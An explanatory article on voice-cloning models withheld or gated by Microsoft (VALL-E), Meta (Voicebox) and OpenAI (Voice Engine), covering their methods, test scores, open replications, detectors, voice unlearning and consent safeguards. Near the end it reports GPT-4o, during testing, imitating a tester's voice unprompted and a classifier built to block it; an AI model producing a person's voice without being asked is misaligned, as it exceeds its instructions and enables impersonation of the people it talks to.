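# Voice-cloning models that AI labs held back: VALL-E, Voicebox and Voice Engine

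## Microsoft's VALL-E: a voice copied from three seconds of speech

Voice cloning means generating speech that sounds like a particular real person. It can restore the voices of people who have lost them to illness, dub a film in the actor's own voice, or help a caller impersonate someone. Between January 2023 and June 2024, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each showed a system that could clone a voice from seconds of recorded speech, but none released its system broadly. The first was Microsoft's VALL-E.

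For most of the decades that text-to-speech software has existed, developers built each voice separately from hours of studio recordings. In zero-shot text-to-speech, the user instead supplies a text and one short recording (the speech sample) of someone whose voice was not in the training data, and the model reads the text in that person's voice without any retraining. Earlier systems also tried to imitate new speakers, either by briefly retraining on the new voice or by using a separate network to represent it as a list of numbers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), who introduced VALL-E in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, reported that the quality of these systems dropped sharply when the speaker was new to them.

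Researchers score such systems in a few standard ways. Word error rate is the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong in the generated audio, so a lower rate means clearer speech. To measure speaker similarity, a speaker-recognition model compares two recordings and returns a number between −1 and 1, with higher numbers for closer voices. Human listeners also rate how natural a clip sounds and how much it resembles the target speaker.

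Releasing a model can mean publishing a paper that explains the method, a page of audio samples, the code, or the weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model). A lab can also keep all of these and sell use of the model through its own service, perhaps only to customers it has approved (gated access). The weights matter most for misuse because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer, who cannot take them back. Someone who has only the paper must repeat the training, which takes data, computing time and some skill. Microsoft published VALL-E's paper and samples but kept the weights.

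### How the model works

Raw audio is hard for a language model to handle because each measurement in a 16-bit recording can take any of 65,536 values, and speech needs more than ten thousand measurements a second. Wang and colleagues therefore began with EnCodec, a freely available audio compression program made of neural networks. EnCodec converts 24,000 measurements a second into 75 frames a second. It describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code adds finer detail by correcting part of what the earlier ones missed.

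Ten seconds of audio becomes 24,000 × 10 / 320 = 750 frames of eight codes each, a table of 750 rows and 8 columns. EnCodec's decoder turns such a table back into sound. A model can therefore produce speech by filling in a table with whole numbers, which language models are good at.

VALL-E uses two models. A sequential model generates the first column from top to bottom. Its input is the phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) for both the words in the speech sample and the new words to be spoken, followed by the sample's first-column codes. The model predicts one code at a time, adding each to the column before predicting the next, as a chatbot does with words. In effect it continues a recording that began with the speech sample, and the most likely continuation has the same person talking. The model also determines how long the speech lasts, which is useful because people talk at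 different speeds. It draws each code at random according to the predicted probabilities, because searching for the most probable sequence could send it into an endless loop. As a result, the same sentence comes out a little differently each time.

A fill-in model then completes the other seven columns. It handles one column per pass and all the rows at once, using the text, all eight columns of the speech sample, and the columns already complete. If x is the text, S the sample's table and c₁ to c₈ the columns of the new one, the two models together estimate

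p(c₁…c₈ | x, S) = p(c₁ | x, S₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, S) × … × p(c₈ | c₁…c₇, x, S)

where S₁ is the first column of the sample. The sequential model supplies the first factor and the fill-in model the other seven.

The sequential model learned to predict the next code in 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. That also enabled it to continue in an unfamiliar voice, without separate training on cloning. The recordings had no transcripts, so the researchers transcribed them with a speech recogniser and accepted its mistakes. Earlier systems had trained on 600 hours or less, mostly of cleaner speech.

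Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see what each contributed. When they withheld the speech sample from the sequential model but not the fill-in model, speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the word error rate stayed at 5.9 percent. In a companion test, they gave the fill-in model a correct first column. Adding the text cut the word error rate from 19.6 to 3.0 percent, and then adding the sample raised similarity from 0.541 to 0.732 while barely changing the errors. So VALL-E takes the words from the text and the speaker's identity mostly from the sample. This means that cloning a new person requires no new training, and a developer that has handed over the weights has no later chance to ask whether the speaker agreed.

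### What the tests found, and what the training cost

Microsoft compared VALL-E with YourTTS, an earlier model whose weights anyone could download. The main test used three-second speech samples from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings by speakers who were not in VALL-E's training data.

| | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Listeners' similarity rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
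| YourTTS | 7.7% | 0.337 | 3.45 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | 0.580 | 4.38 |
| Real recordings | 2.2% | 0.754 | 4.5 |

VALL-E's large gain was in similarity to the speaker's voice. Its speech was only somewhat clearer than that of systems people could already download. Listeners found it slightly more natural than YourTTS, by 0.12 on a scale from −3 to 3, and slightly less natural than real speech, by 0.17. The panels were small, with twelve people judging naturalness and six judging similarity, on forty clips.

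VCTK, a collection of short sentences read in many accents, was harder. Listeners rated VALL-E's similarity to the original speakers at 3.81, against 3.70 for YourTTS, even though YourTTS had been trained on most of those speakers. Real recordings scored 4.29. VALL-E also copied other features of the sample, such as an echo or an angry tone. It sometimes slurred, dropped or repeated words, which the researchers attributed to the sequential model. Meta's Voicebox beat these early results within six months.

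Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on sixteen Nvidia V100 graphics processors, hardware within reach of a university department or a modest company. They also published the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate, and the audiobook collection and codec they used were public. Microsoft had therefore withheld the model's weights but published the method, and most of what it required was free. The next version seemed to need less data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VALL-E 2*, again used sixteen V100s and found that 10,000 hours of speech gave nearly the same LibriSpeech results as 50,000.

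### VALL-E 2 and "human parity"

VALL-E 2, which Microsoft presented in June 2024, keeps the two-model design and improves the part that generates codes in sequence. Unrestricted random draws produce errors, while draws limited to the most likely codes can get stuck repeating one of them. VALL-E 2 draws from the most likely codes by default, but draws again from the full range if the chosen code has occurred too often in the last ten steps. It can also predict codes in groups, which shortens the sequence and speeds up generation.

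Chen and colleagues announced that the result had reached "human parity", which they defined narrowly as synthetic speech scoring at least as well as real recordings on word error rate, naturalness and similarity. On LibriSpeech, the synthetic speech had a word error rate of 1.5 percent, against 1.6 percent for real speech. Listeners rated its naturalness 0.033 above real speech, which is a tie, and its similarity at 4.61, against 4.13 for real speech.

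VALL-E 2's clones probably scored higher on similarity than real recordings because listeners judged each clip against the speech sample. A clone imitates that sample, whereas another real recording of the same speaker may differ in mood or pace. The original VALL-E, retrained for this test, also outscored real speech on similarity, with 4.45. The speaker-recognition model, however, rated VALL-E 2 below real speech, with a similarity of 0.643 against 0.779 for pairs of real recordings. Compression accounts for part of that gap, because real speech passed through the codec scored 0.715.

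On VCTK the evidence for parity was weaker. The best version tied with real speech on similarity, at 4.47, when given three-second samples, but scored 4.26 against 4.74 with ten-second samples, presumably because listeners had more to compare. Chen and colleagues state that their conclusion rests on these two datasets alone. Both consist of people reading English sentences aloud, and neither test involved a phone call, a relative of the speaker, or a bank's voice check, so "parity" here doesn't measure how often the system would deceive anyone.

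### The reasons Microsoft gave

The 2023 paper discusses misuse in a short paragraph at the end. Wang and colleagues name two dangers, "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker". They say it is possible to build a detector for VALL-E's output, and that they will apply Microsoft's AI principles as they develop the models further. They do not mention withholding the weights.

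On the VALL-E page of its *VALL-E Family* website, Microsoft says the material is for research demonstration only. In an ethics statement, the company explains that its experiments assumed the speaker had agreed to have their voice cloned. It adds that any real-world version should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a model that detects synthetic speech.

For VALL-E 2, Microsoft added that it had "no plans to incorporate VALL-E 2 into a product" or to widen public access, wording that was still in place in July 2026. The ethics statement opens with this, then lists good uses, from education to accessibility, and notes that quality depends on the sample and on background noise, before giving the two risks from the 2023 paper. Microsoft never writes that it is holding the model back because of those risks.

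Press coverage presented the risks as the reason for not releasing VALL-E 2, a connection the ethics statement does not explicitly make. The headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* went on to call the system "too dangerous to release, scientists say", though the article quotes no scientist saying so. The article quotes the statement's "no plans" sentence and its sentence about risks as if they were consecutive, omitting the two between them. Mashable, Tom's Guide, Digital Trends and TechSpot used similar headlines within days. The OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* lists this coverage and includes an AI-generated summary according to which the developers considered the model too dangerous for the public.

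Concern about misuse may well have been why Microsoft did not release VALL-E, and readers can reasonably infer this from an ethics statement that contains both "no plans" and "potential risks". But Microsoft used the same "no plans" sentence for VALL-E R, a variant whose selling points were speed and fewer misread words, so the sentence looks more like a standard notice than a judgment that VALL-E was unusually dangerous. The sentence also begins with "currently" in both places, so it commits the company to very little. Microsoft named the risk in the statement but did not give it as the reason for withholding the model.

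### Unofficial copies

Programmers began to rebuild VALL-E in the month the paper came out. By 12 January, enhuiz (2023) had posted *An unofficial PyTorch implementation of VALL-E* and called it a toy. The code came without a trained model, and enhuiz warned that the accompanying example, fitted to a single recording, was "not usable".

Another developer, lifeiteng, built a more complete version in *VALL-E*, training a model of the size given in the paper on one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The training data was 560 hours of speech, less than a hundredth of what Microsoft used. lifeiteng, a volunteer working alone, published the code and some samples but withheld the good weights "To avoid abuse", a reason Microsoft had not explicitly given for holding back its own model.

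In March 2023 Microsoft presented VALL-E X, an extension that makes a cloned voice speak another language, again without releasing code or weights. On 14 August Plachtaa (2023) released trained weights for an unofficial version of VALL-E X, under a licence that permits almost any use, and credited lifeiteng's project for the training code. The program needs three to ten seconds of somebody's speech and runs on a graphics card with six gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary gaming computer has. The public therefore had a working model similar to VALL-E about seven months after the VALL-E paper, partly through code by lifeiteng, who had tried to prevent abuse.

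It is harder to establish how good it was. Plachtaa's *Demo of reproduced VALL-E X* lists 704 hours of English training speech, compared with more than 70,000 for Microsoft's model, and presents the samples side by side without scoring them. Other attempts suggest that the method was hard to reproduce. A separate project was also called *An unofficial PyTorch implementation of VALL-E* (2023), and its developer was "still trying to produce a decent model" that August and complained about the computing power required. *VALL-E Revisited* (2024), an academic replication, managed with 221 hours of clean speech in two languages, but reports unstable training in the fill-in model and difficulty with the settings for the random draws. The open-source audio project Amphion promised only, in its *VALL-E*, that its version could match the original paper "if trained properly". Amphion did release trained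 models, and Replicate's *ttsds/amphion_valle* offers three of them for about 0.6 cents per run.

The copies only partly undid Microsoft's decision to withhold VALL-E. They made this kind of cloning available to anyone willing to do a little technical work, but there is no good evidence that the early copies matched the quality of Microsoft's model, and Plachtaa's training data give some reason to doubt it.

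### The service Microsoft sold

Microsoft meanwhile put voice cloning on the market. *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (Liao, 2023) announced Personal Voice, a service in the company's Azure cloud business, on 15 November 2023, seven months before VALL-E 2. The service copied a speaker's voice from one minute of audio and could generate speech in that voice in about a hundred languages. Liao does not mention VALL-E, so the announcement does not show that Personal Voice was based on it.

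Azure customers had to apply for access, and Microsoft approved them for only two uses. One was dubbing for entertainment, and the other was apps, such as those for smart speakers or games, where the customer controlled what the voice could say and nobody could export the audio. Every cloned speaker had to record a spoken statement of consent, and Microsoft watermarked the output so that software could recognise it. These requirements are similar to the safeguards in the VALL-E ethics statement, under which any real-world version should include the speaker's approval and a way to detect synthesised speech.

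Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* adds a rule aimed more directly at impersonation. Customers must make their users record set scripts inside the app and must block the use of existing recordings. An impostor usually has only existing recordings, such as a voicemail greeting or a clip from a video, so the rule blocks the obvious way to copy someone's voice, as long as customers enforce it.

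The amount of speech required has since come down. Microsoft lists a range of 5 to 90 seconds for a later personal voice model, DragonV2.1. MAI-Voice-2, which the company launched in June 2026, needs 5 to 60 seconds. In the listening tests reported in Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026), 45.5 percent of 2,222 responses favored the synthetic speech, 44 percent favored the real recording, and the rest were ties. VALL-E 2 had become famous for roughly the same standard of naturalness. Microsoft charges $22 per million characters for MAI-Voice-2. Customers who want to clone a voice must still apply for access and upload the speaker's recorded consent, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026).

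## Meta's Voicebox: the paper and a detector's design published, the model and code kept

Meta announced Voicebox on 16 June 2023, five months after Microsoft published the VALL-E paper. Like VALL-E, Voicebox could read any text in a stranger's voice, and it needed a speech sample of only two seconds. Meta's researchers had built it as a general tool for generating speech and for repairing and editing recordings, so cloning was only one of its uses. Meta published the method but kept the model back, and said more plainly than Microsoft that it was doing so because people might misuse it.

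### Learning to fill gaps

In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained the model on a single task. They blanked out a stretch of a recording of someone reading aloud and had the model reconstruct the missing speech from the remaining audio and the full transcript. The gap covered at least 70 percent of the recording, and three times in ten it covered everything, leaving only the text. They trained the English version on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and a second version on 50,000 hours in six languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Polish and Portuguese.

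Voicebox works with a spectrogram, a table that records the strength of the sound in each of 80 frequency bands, 100 times a second, whereas VALL-E works with the whole-number codes of an audio compressor. Voicebox first uses a small network to estimate how long each phoneme in the gap should last. A larger network, with 330 million weights, then fills in the missing part of the spectrogram. Finally, a vocoder, a network called HiFi-GAN, turns the spectrogram into an audible waveform.

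The larger network learned by flow matching, a method for turning random noise into something that resembles the training data. Take a real spectrogram s and a table n of the same size, filled with random numbers, and pick a random point on the straight line between them:

pₜ = (1 − t)n + ts, with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0 the point is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is real speech. Travelling from one to the other at a steady speed means always moving in the direction s − n. The network v receives the point, the value of t, the surrounding audio a and the timed text w, and must predict that direction. Apart from a negligible constant, the training loss is

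loss = average of ‖ m × [(s − n) − v(pₜ, t, a, w)] ‖²

where m is 1 inside the gap and 0 elsewhere, so only errors in the missing speech count.

To generate speech, the program starts from fresh noise, computes a direction, takes a small step, and repeats. The path bends a little because many readings could fit the same gap and the network's prediction averages over them, but it is straight enough to need few steps. Voicebox used 32 evaluations of the network by default, and Le and colleagues found that fewer than ten could give very good speech. They also trained a version with an older diffusion method, which follows more complicated paths. After equal training and with eight evaluations each, the diffusion version had a word error rate of 42.3 percent, against 2.2 percent for flow matching.

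### Why cloning comes with the rest

To clone a voice, the user joins the speech sample to a blank stretch and supplies a transcript of the sample followed by the words to be generated. Voicebox treats the two as one recording with a gap, and fills the gap with speech in the sample's voice. To correct a misspoken word, the user blanks out that word and changes the transcript. If a dog barks over a sentence, the user blanks out the spoiled part and leaves the transcript alone. Le and colleagues tested noise removal on clips with loud noise over half of each one. A speech recogniser got 41.2 percent of the words wrong in the noisy clips, but only 2.0 percent after Voicebox had regenerated the noisy half.

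To repair a gap in a recording well, a model has to match the voice on either side of it, so a model that can repair a stranger's recording can also imitate that stranger. Repair differs from cloning mostly in the length of the gap and the words that fill it. A company running Voicebox as a service could refuse to fill long gaps or generate new sentences, but anyone with the weights could ignore those limits. Meta therefore could not simply release the editing ability without the cloning ability.

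### What the tests found

On the LibriSpeech test that Microsoft had used for VALL-E, Voicebox had a word error rate of 1.9 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for VALL-E and 2.2 percent for real recordings. Its speaker similarity was 0.681, compared with VALL-E's 0.580, when each clone was measured against a sample that had passed through the system's own audio decoder. Measured against the original sample, Voicebox scored 0.662 and real recordings of the same speakers scored 0.754. Listeners rated Voicebox's similarity to the speaker at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.19 for the downloadable YourTTS and 4.01 for real recordings.

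The multilingual version could also reproduce a voice in another language. It averaged a 5.2 percent word error rate, against 10.9 percent for YourTTS, and a voice similarity score of 0.481, against 0.335. All of this was read speech, and Le and colleagues warned that a model trained on audiobooks may not do well at casual conversation, which includes laughter and sounds such as "um-hmm".

Meta's claim of "up to 20 times faster" than VALL-E applies to Voicebox's fastest setting, which produced ten seconds of audio in about 0.31 seconds. With 64 evaluations, Voicebox was slightly slower than VALL-E.

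Microsoft's decision to withhold VALL-E made these comparisons harder. Le and colleagues had to rely on Microsoft's published scores, plus one similarity result they got by writing to the VALL-E team. They left VALL-E out of their listening tests because "the model is not available", so the paper has no evidence on which of the two sounded better to people. To compare speed, they rebuilt VALL-E themselves. Their copy took 6.2 seconds where the original took 10, so the factor of twenty, if anything, understates Voicebox's advantage. Smaller research groups, with far fewer resources than Meta, would soon have the same trouble with Voicebox.

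### The reason Meta gave

In *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), Meta said that "because of the potential risks of misuse" it was not making the model or code public "at this time". It did not say what would change that decision. Microsoft had mentioned the risks and its lack of release plans in the same statement, but had not given the risks as the reason. Meta's newsroom version of *Introducing Voicebox*, written for general readers, lists the model's uses but does not mention the decision.

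The decision stood out because Meta was then the large American company most associated with giving models away. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, language models whose weights developers could download and use commercially under Meta's licence. Maginative's *Take a listen to Voicebox, Meta's new generative AI for speech* pointed out at the time that Meta had made many other models and their code freely available, at least for non-commercial use. That record makes Meta's stated reason, the risk of misuse, easier to believe than it would be from a company that releases nothing. Copyright doesn't look like a hidden motive, since the training data were public-domain audiobooks. Meta may also have seen commercial value in keeping the model, but the misuse explanation fits its behaviour reasonably well.

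Meta wrote that it was sharing the paper so that other researchers could build on the work, and some did.

### A detector that probably heard the vocoder

To mitigate the risk of misuse, Meta published the design and test results of a detector it called "highly effective". Le and colleagues trained a small network to tell real recordings from clips in which Voicebox had regenerated 30, 50 or 90 percent of the speech. The network made no mistakes at any of the three levels.

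Le and colleagues concluded that the detector most likely got that perfect score by recognising traces of the vocoder, HiFi-GAN. It could just as easily tell untouched human recordings from the same recordings converted to a spectrogram and back with HiFi-GAN. So the researchers ran a fairer test in which the real speech had also been through HiFi-GAN.

| Share of speech regenerated by Voicebox | Accuracy against untouched recordings | Accuracy against recordings passed through the vocoder |
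|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.9% |
| 90% | 100% | 90.7% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. At the 30 percent level, the published figures imply that the detector missed about a third of the altered clips and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the genuine ones. Le and colleagues blamed this partly on averaging the score over the whole clip, most of which was real. But detecting small changes to a genuine recording matters, because altering one phrase can reverse the meaning of what somebody said.

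The paper reports no tests on audio from other systems. A detector that relies on traces left by HiFi-GAN might well miss a clone made with a different vocoder, and might flag innocent speech that had passed through HiFi-GAN. While Meta kept Voicebox private, a fraudster would have used another system, and there is no evidence that the detector would have caught cloned speech from that system.

### The recipe without the weights

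In June 2024 researchers at Microsoft presented E2 TTS, which simplified Voicebox by dropping the network that estimates phoneme lengths. It pads the text with filler symbols to match the audio's length, and the model learns which sound goes where. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) found in *F5-TTS* that this design trained slowly and sometimes failed to follow the text. The group, centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published its own version that October. This version processes the text separately before combining it with the audio, and takes more of its generation steps near the noisy start, where the outline of the speech forms.

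F5-TTS still uses Voicebox's core method. It learns to fill gaps covering 70 to 100 percent of a recording, given the surrounding audio and the text, with the same flow-matching loss. It has 336 million weights, almost the same number as Voicebox's audio model. Chen, Niu and colleagues trained it on about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech from Emilia, a public collection, using eight Nvidia A100 processors for just over a week. They released the code under the permissive MIT licence and the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use.

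Because they could not run Voicebox, they could only compare its published scores with their own. The closest comparison uses LibriSpeech recordings and a similar speech recogniser, but not the same clips.

| | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Real recordings in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox (2023) | 1.9% | 0.662 | 2.2% and 0.754 |
| F5-TTS (2024) | 2.2% | 0.66 | 1.9% and 0.69 |

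Voicebox was probably a little clearer than F5-TTS. F5-TTS came closer to the score for real speech on similarity, but the clips were different, so that comparison is weak evidence. Sixteen months after Meta withheld Voicebox, anyone could download a model of roughly the same quality. F5-TTS took about 1.5 seconds to generate ten seconds of speech on an RTX 3090, a graphics card sold to gamers.

Even the large training collection was unnecessary. The same researchers trained a model half the size on 585 hours of speech and got a word error rate of 2.2 percent with similarity of 0.60. At the speed they report, training took about 40 hours on eight H100 processors.

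Their ethics statement warns of "spoofing voice identification", much the same danger that Microsoft and Meta had named, and says "it should be imperative to implement watermarks" and develop a detector. They released the weights despite these concerns.

Other open models used parts of the same method. Alibaba's CosyVoice, released a few months before F5-TTS and trained on 170,000 hours of speech, uses a language model to plan the speech and flow matching to produce the sound. In tests by Chen, Niu and colleagues, it matched F5-TTS on similarity, at 0.66, but made more errors, at 3.6 percent. *Towards Flow-Matching-based TTS without Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) changes F5-TTS's training target so that the network no longer has to run twice at every step. Voicebox also ran its network twice, which doubles the computation.

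### Teaching a model to forget a voice

Even if cloning can't be removed from a model like Voicebox, it may be possible to stop the model from cloning particular people. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. They first had to train their own Voicebox, on 50,000 hours of audiobooks, and came close to Meta's results, with a word error rate of 2.1 percent and similarity of 0.649. They then chose ten speakers whose voices the model should no longer be able to clone.

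Retraining from scratch without those ten people barely helped. The model still imitated them with a similarity of 0.687, down from 0.708, because it can copy voices that weren't in its training data. Kim and colleagues therefore relied on the fact that Voicebox, when given text but no speech sample, reads in a voice that varies with the starting noise. They generated such readings with the original model and trained a copy of it to produce them whenever it received a sample from one of the ten. For everyone else, they continued the ordinary training.

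Similarity to the ten speakers fell to 0.169. Recordings of two different people average 0.09 on this scale, with a quarter of pairs above 0.17, so the output resembled the forgotten speakers little more than a stranger's voice would. For other speakers, similarity fell only from 0.649 to 0.631, and the word error rate rose from 2.1 to 2.5 percent. The method also worked on a person who was not in the original training data, which matters because most people who might want protection would not be in that data either.

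However, making the model forget ten people took 145,000 training steps, on top of the 500,000 that had produced it, and about 15 minutes of speech from each person. The altered model was slightly worse at removing noise, and the new voices it generated were less varied. Kim and colleagues worry that protecting one person could deny the technology to others who sound similar, though they saw little sign of this. For samples that closely resembled a forgotten voice, similarity fell only from 0.637 to 0.622.

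Someone with the weights can partly undo the forgetting. When Kim and colleagues retrained the altered model on 15 minutes of speech from each forgotten person, similarity to those people rose back to 0.735, although the model became bad at imitating anyone else. One minute per person was not enough. Kim and colleagues argue, fairly, that an attacker with that much speech could train another system instead. The method therefore protects private individuals better than politicians or actors, whose recordings are easy to find. It is also opt-out, so everyone who has not asked to be forgotten remains as easy to clone as before.

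### What Meta offered later

On 30 November, Meta's *Audiobox* (2023) introduced a successor to Voicebox that could also make sound effects and change a voice to match a written description. In *Audiobox*, Vyas, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept Voicebox's training objective and reported a similarity of 0.745 on LibriSpeech, well above Voicebox's. Meta offered Audiobox to hand-picked speech researchers under a research-only licence.

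Meta gave the public a demo, which by 11 December let visitors clone their own voices. Visitors had to read aloud a prompt that changed every few moments, which made it hard to submit a recording of somebody else, and the output carried an inaudible watermark. According to VentureBeat's *Meta unveils Audiobox, an AI that clones voices and generates ambient sounds*, Meta barred commercial use and excluded residents of Illinois and Texas, whose laws restrict the collection of such voice data. The reporter's wife and child found the clone of his voice "eerily similar". Within six months of withholding Voicebox, Meta was letting the public use a stronger cloning model, but on its own site and with a check on whose voice they used. The demo had closed by February 2026.

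Voice cloning has since become an ordinary feature of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2025 Meta launched automatic dubbing of reels, the networks' short videos, in the speaker's own voice. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI voice translation feature rolls out globally*, the feature began with English and Spanish and was open to anyone with a public Instagram account and to Facebook creators with at least 1,000 followers. By July 2026 Meta was extending it to fourteen languages on Instagram, according to an update to Meta (2025), *Discover Reels From Around the World With Meta AI Translation*. Every dubbed reel carries a label. Meta does not say in that post whether the feature is based on Voicebox. Users have much less freedom to invent a speech for someone than they would with a model that reads any text they type, because the feature translates what the person in the video said.

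In November, Meta added spoken conversation to Muse, the AI agent it launched in 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*, reports that American users can choose among hundreds of voices.

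## OpenAI's Voice Engine: preset voices for everyone, copied voices for a few

Microsoft and Meta did not release VALL-E or Voicebox to the public at all. OpenAI held back only the option to copy a person's voice from a recording with its own model, Voice Engine. When OpenAI presented the model on 29 March 2024, ChatGPT users had been listening to its preset voices for six months, and any developer could pay to use them.

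### A cloning model in everyday use

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) dates the first version of Voice Engine to late 2022, shortly before Microsoft published the VALL-E paper. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes what followed. In May 2023 the company began looking for professional actors to voice ChatGPT, and that summer it demonstrated the model to senior policymakers. It launched ChatGPT's spoken mode in September. In November it added text-to-speech to its API, the interface through which other companies' software can use its models. Developers could choose among six preset synthetic voices that OpenAI had picked.

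Voice Engine made each of the six preset voices by cloning an actor's voice from a 15-second sample. This "really surprised" the programmer Willison (2024), who had already built a tool on the service. Anyone using the API that winter was running a voice-cloning model with a preset speech sample. To offer custom voices, OpenAI mainly had to let customers supply the sample.

According to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI had planned to give custom voices to 100 developers on 7 March 2024 and had already set prices. It postponed the launch, and three weeks later it announced a preview without opening sign-ups. On 19 March, it had filed a trademark application that Fortune (2024) took as a sign of plans for a speech business. OpenAI therefore held back a product it was almost ready to sell, which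 is better evidence of restraint than a research lab not releasing a prototype.

OpenAI wrote that it was taking a cautious approach to a wider release "due to the potential for synthetic voice misuse", and it called the dangers especially pressing in an election year. Two months earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. BGR suspected that the company wanted to avoid controversy before the election. If so, the company was still worried about misuse.

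### How the model copies a voice

OpenAI has described the method only in outline. It trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text, across many voices, accents and styles. To clone a voice, the model needs a 15-second sample, a transcript of that sample, and the new text. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result is close to how that speaker would read the text. This is called diffusion, an older method related to the flow matching in Voicebox. Like VALL-E and Voicebox, the model needs no retraining for a new speaker.

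Neither of the company's two posts gives the amount of training data, an error rate or a similarity score. Programmers who rebuilt VALL-E could start from a detailed paper, but they had nothing comparable for Voice Engine, so it was the hardest of the three models to copy, although it was the most widely used.

The sample alone determines whose voice Voice Engine produces, so OpenAI could control who chose the sample without changing the model. This worked because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers.

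### What the partners did with it

OpenAI began testing custom voices privately with a small group of partners in late 2023. One was the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island, where the doctors Fatima Mirza, Rohaid Ali and Konstantina Svokos treated a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a vascular brain tumour. They restored her voice using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Patients like her can't record more speech in a studio, so a model that needs only a few seconds of old audio can help them where earlier methods could not.

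HeyGen, a company that makes video avatars, used Voice Engine to translate videos while keeping the speaker's own voice. The model also keeps the accent, so a French speaker's English has a French accent. Dimagi, which builds tools for community health workers, used Voice Engine with GPT-4 to coach them in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya.

Only some of these uses depend on cloning. Dimagi's coaching would probably work with a well-chosen preset voice in the right language, but the patient wanted her own voice back. Withholding custom voices mainly hurts people like her and, to a lesser extent, businesses such as HeyGen, which could turn to rival cloning services.

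### The safeguards

Partners had to obtain the original speaker's explicit, informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right. OpenAI also barred them from building tools that let individual users create their own voices. It watermarked the audio so it could trace clips back to Voice Engine, and monitored how partners used the model.

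Most of these safeguards relied on partners keeping their promises, which is reasonable to expect from a handful of known companies but not from thousands of customers. The watermark helps investigators afterwards, but a grandparent who answers the phone can't check for it. OpenAI did not report how well the watermark survives phone transmission or audio editing.

For any broad release, OpenAI also wanted a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent figures. The list would not protect private individuals, who are the usual targets when a caller poses as a relative in trouble. It could also block people who happen to sound like someone famous.

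In May 2024 OpenAI paused Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, after the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her. The company said that a different actor had recorded Sky in her own natural voice.

### Four requests to everyone else

OpenAI also used the preview to urge banks and others to phase out voice as proof of identity for access to accounts and sensitive information. It asked for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and faster adoption of techniques that track where audio and video come from.

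In July 2025, sixteen months after OpenAI's appeal, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication for moving money, and that this terrified him. Some institutions had therefore not yet met the most concrete of OpenAI's four requests.

Lawmakers had started acting on OpenAI's second request before the company made it. Tennessee passed a law against unauthorised imitation of people's voices that same month, and the Federal Communications Commission had already declared AI-generated voices in scam robocalls illegal, as Axios' *OpenAI reveals artificial intelligence tool to re-create human voices* (2024) noted. On tracking, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, a rule originally due to start in August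 2026. OpenAI tells its own customers to preserve watermarks and similar marks. Fraudsters running open models can ignore such rules. Progress on public education is hard to assess because OpenAI set no target for it.

### GPT-4o and the user's own voice

Voice Engine reads text aloud, whereas GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, takes in and produces speech within a single neural network. Cloning is harder to prevent in GPT-4o because the user's voice is already in the conversation and could serve as a speech sample.

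During testing, GPT‑4o occasionally imitated a tester's voice without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) includes a recording in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI called such cases rare.

The company again allowed only preset voices in GPT-4o. To enforce this, it trained the model on examples in which the correct response was always in the voice supplied with the system message, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. It also added a classifier, a separate program that checks the audio as the model generates it and blocks the output if the voice does not match the chosen preset.

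In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. Its task is easier than that of Meta's Voicebox detector because the allowed voice is specified in advance and the classifier only has to detect departures from it. It can't identify clones made with other systems.

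OpenAI also used Voice Engine's cloning in its own safety work. It used samples from 27 English speakers from many countries to turn written test questions into speech, then checked whether GPT-4o did worse with some voices than with others. The differences were marginal.

In March 2025 OpenAI released new speech models for developers, again with only monitored preset voices. OpenAI's *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) adds that the company was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices. The Decoder wrote that GPT-4o's abilities appeared to have replaced Voice Engine. Two months later, according to BGR, only a short list of partners could still use Voice Engine's cloning.

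### Custom voices, with a consent sentence

According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced custom voices for "eligible customers" on 15 December 2025, almost 21 months after the preview. A week later, in *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) announced "broader access", which suggests that some customers already had the feature. Companies must apply through OpenAI's sales team.

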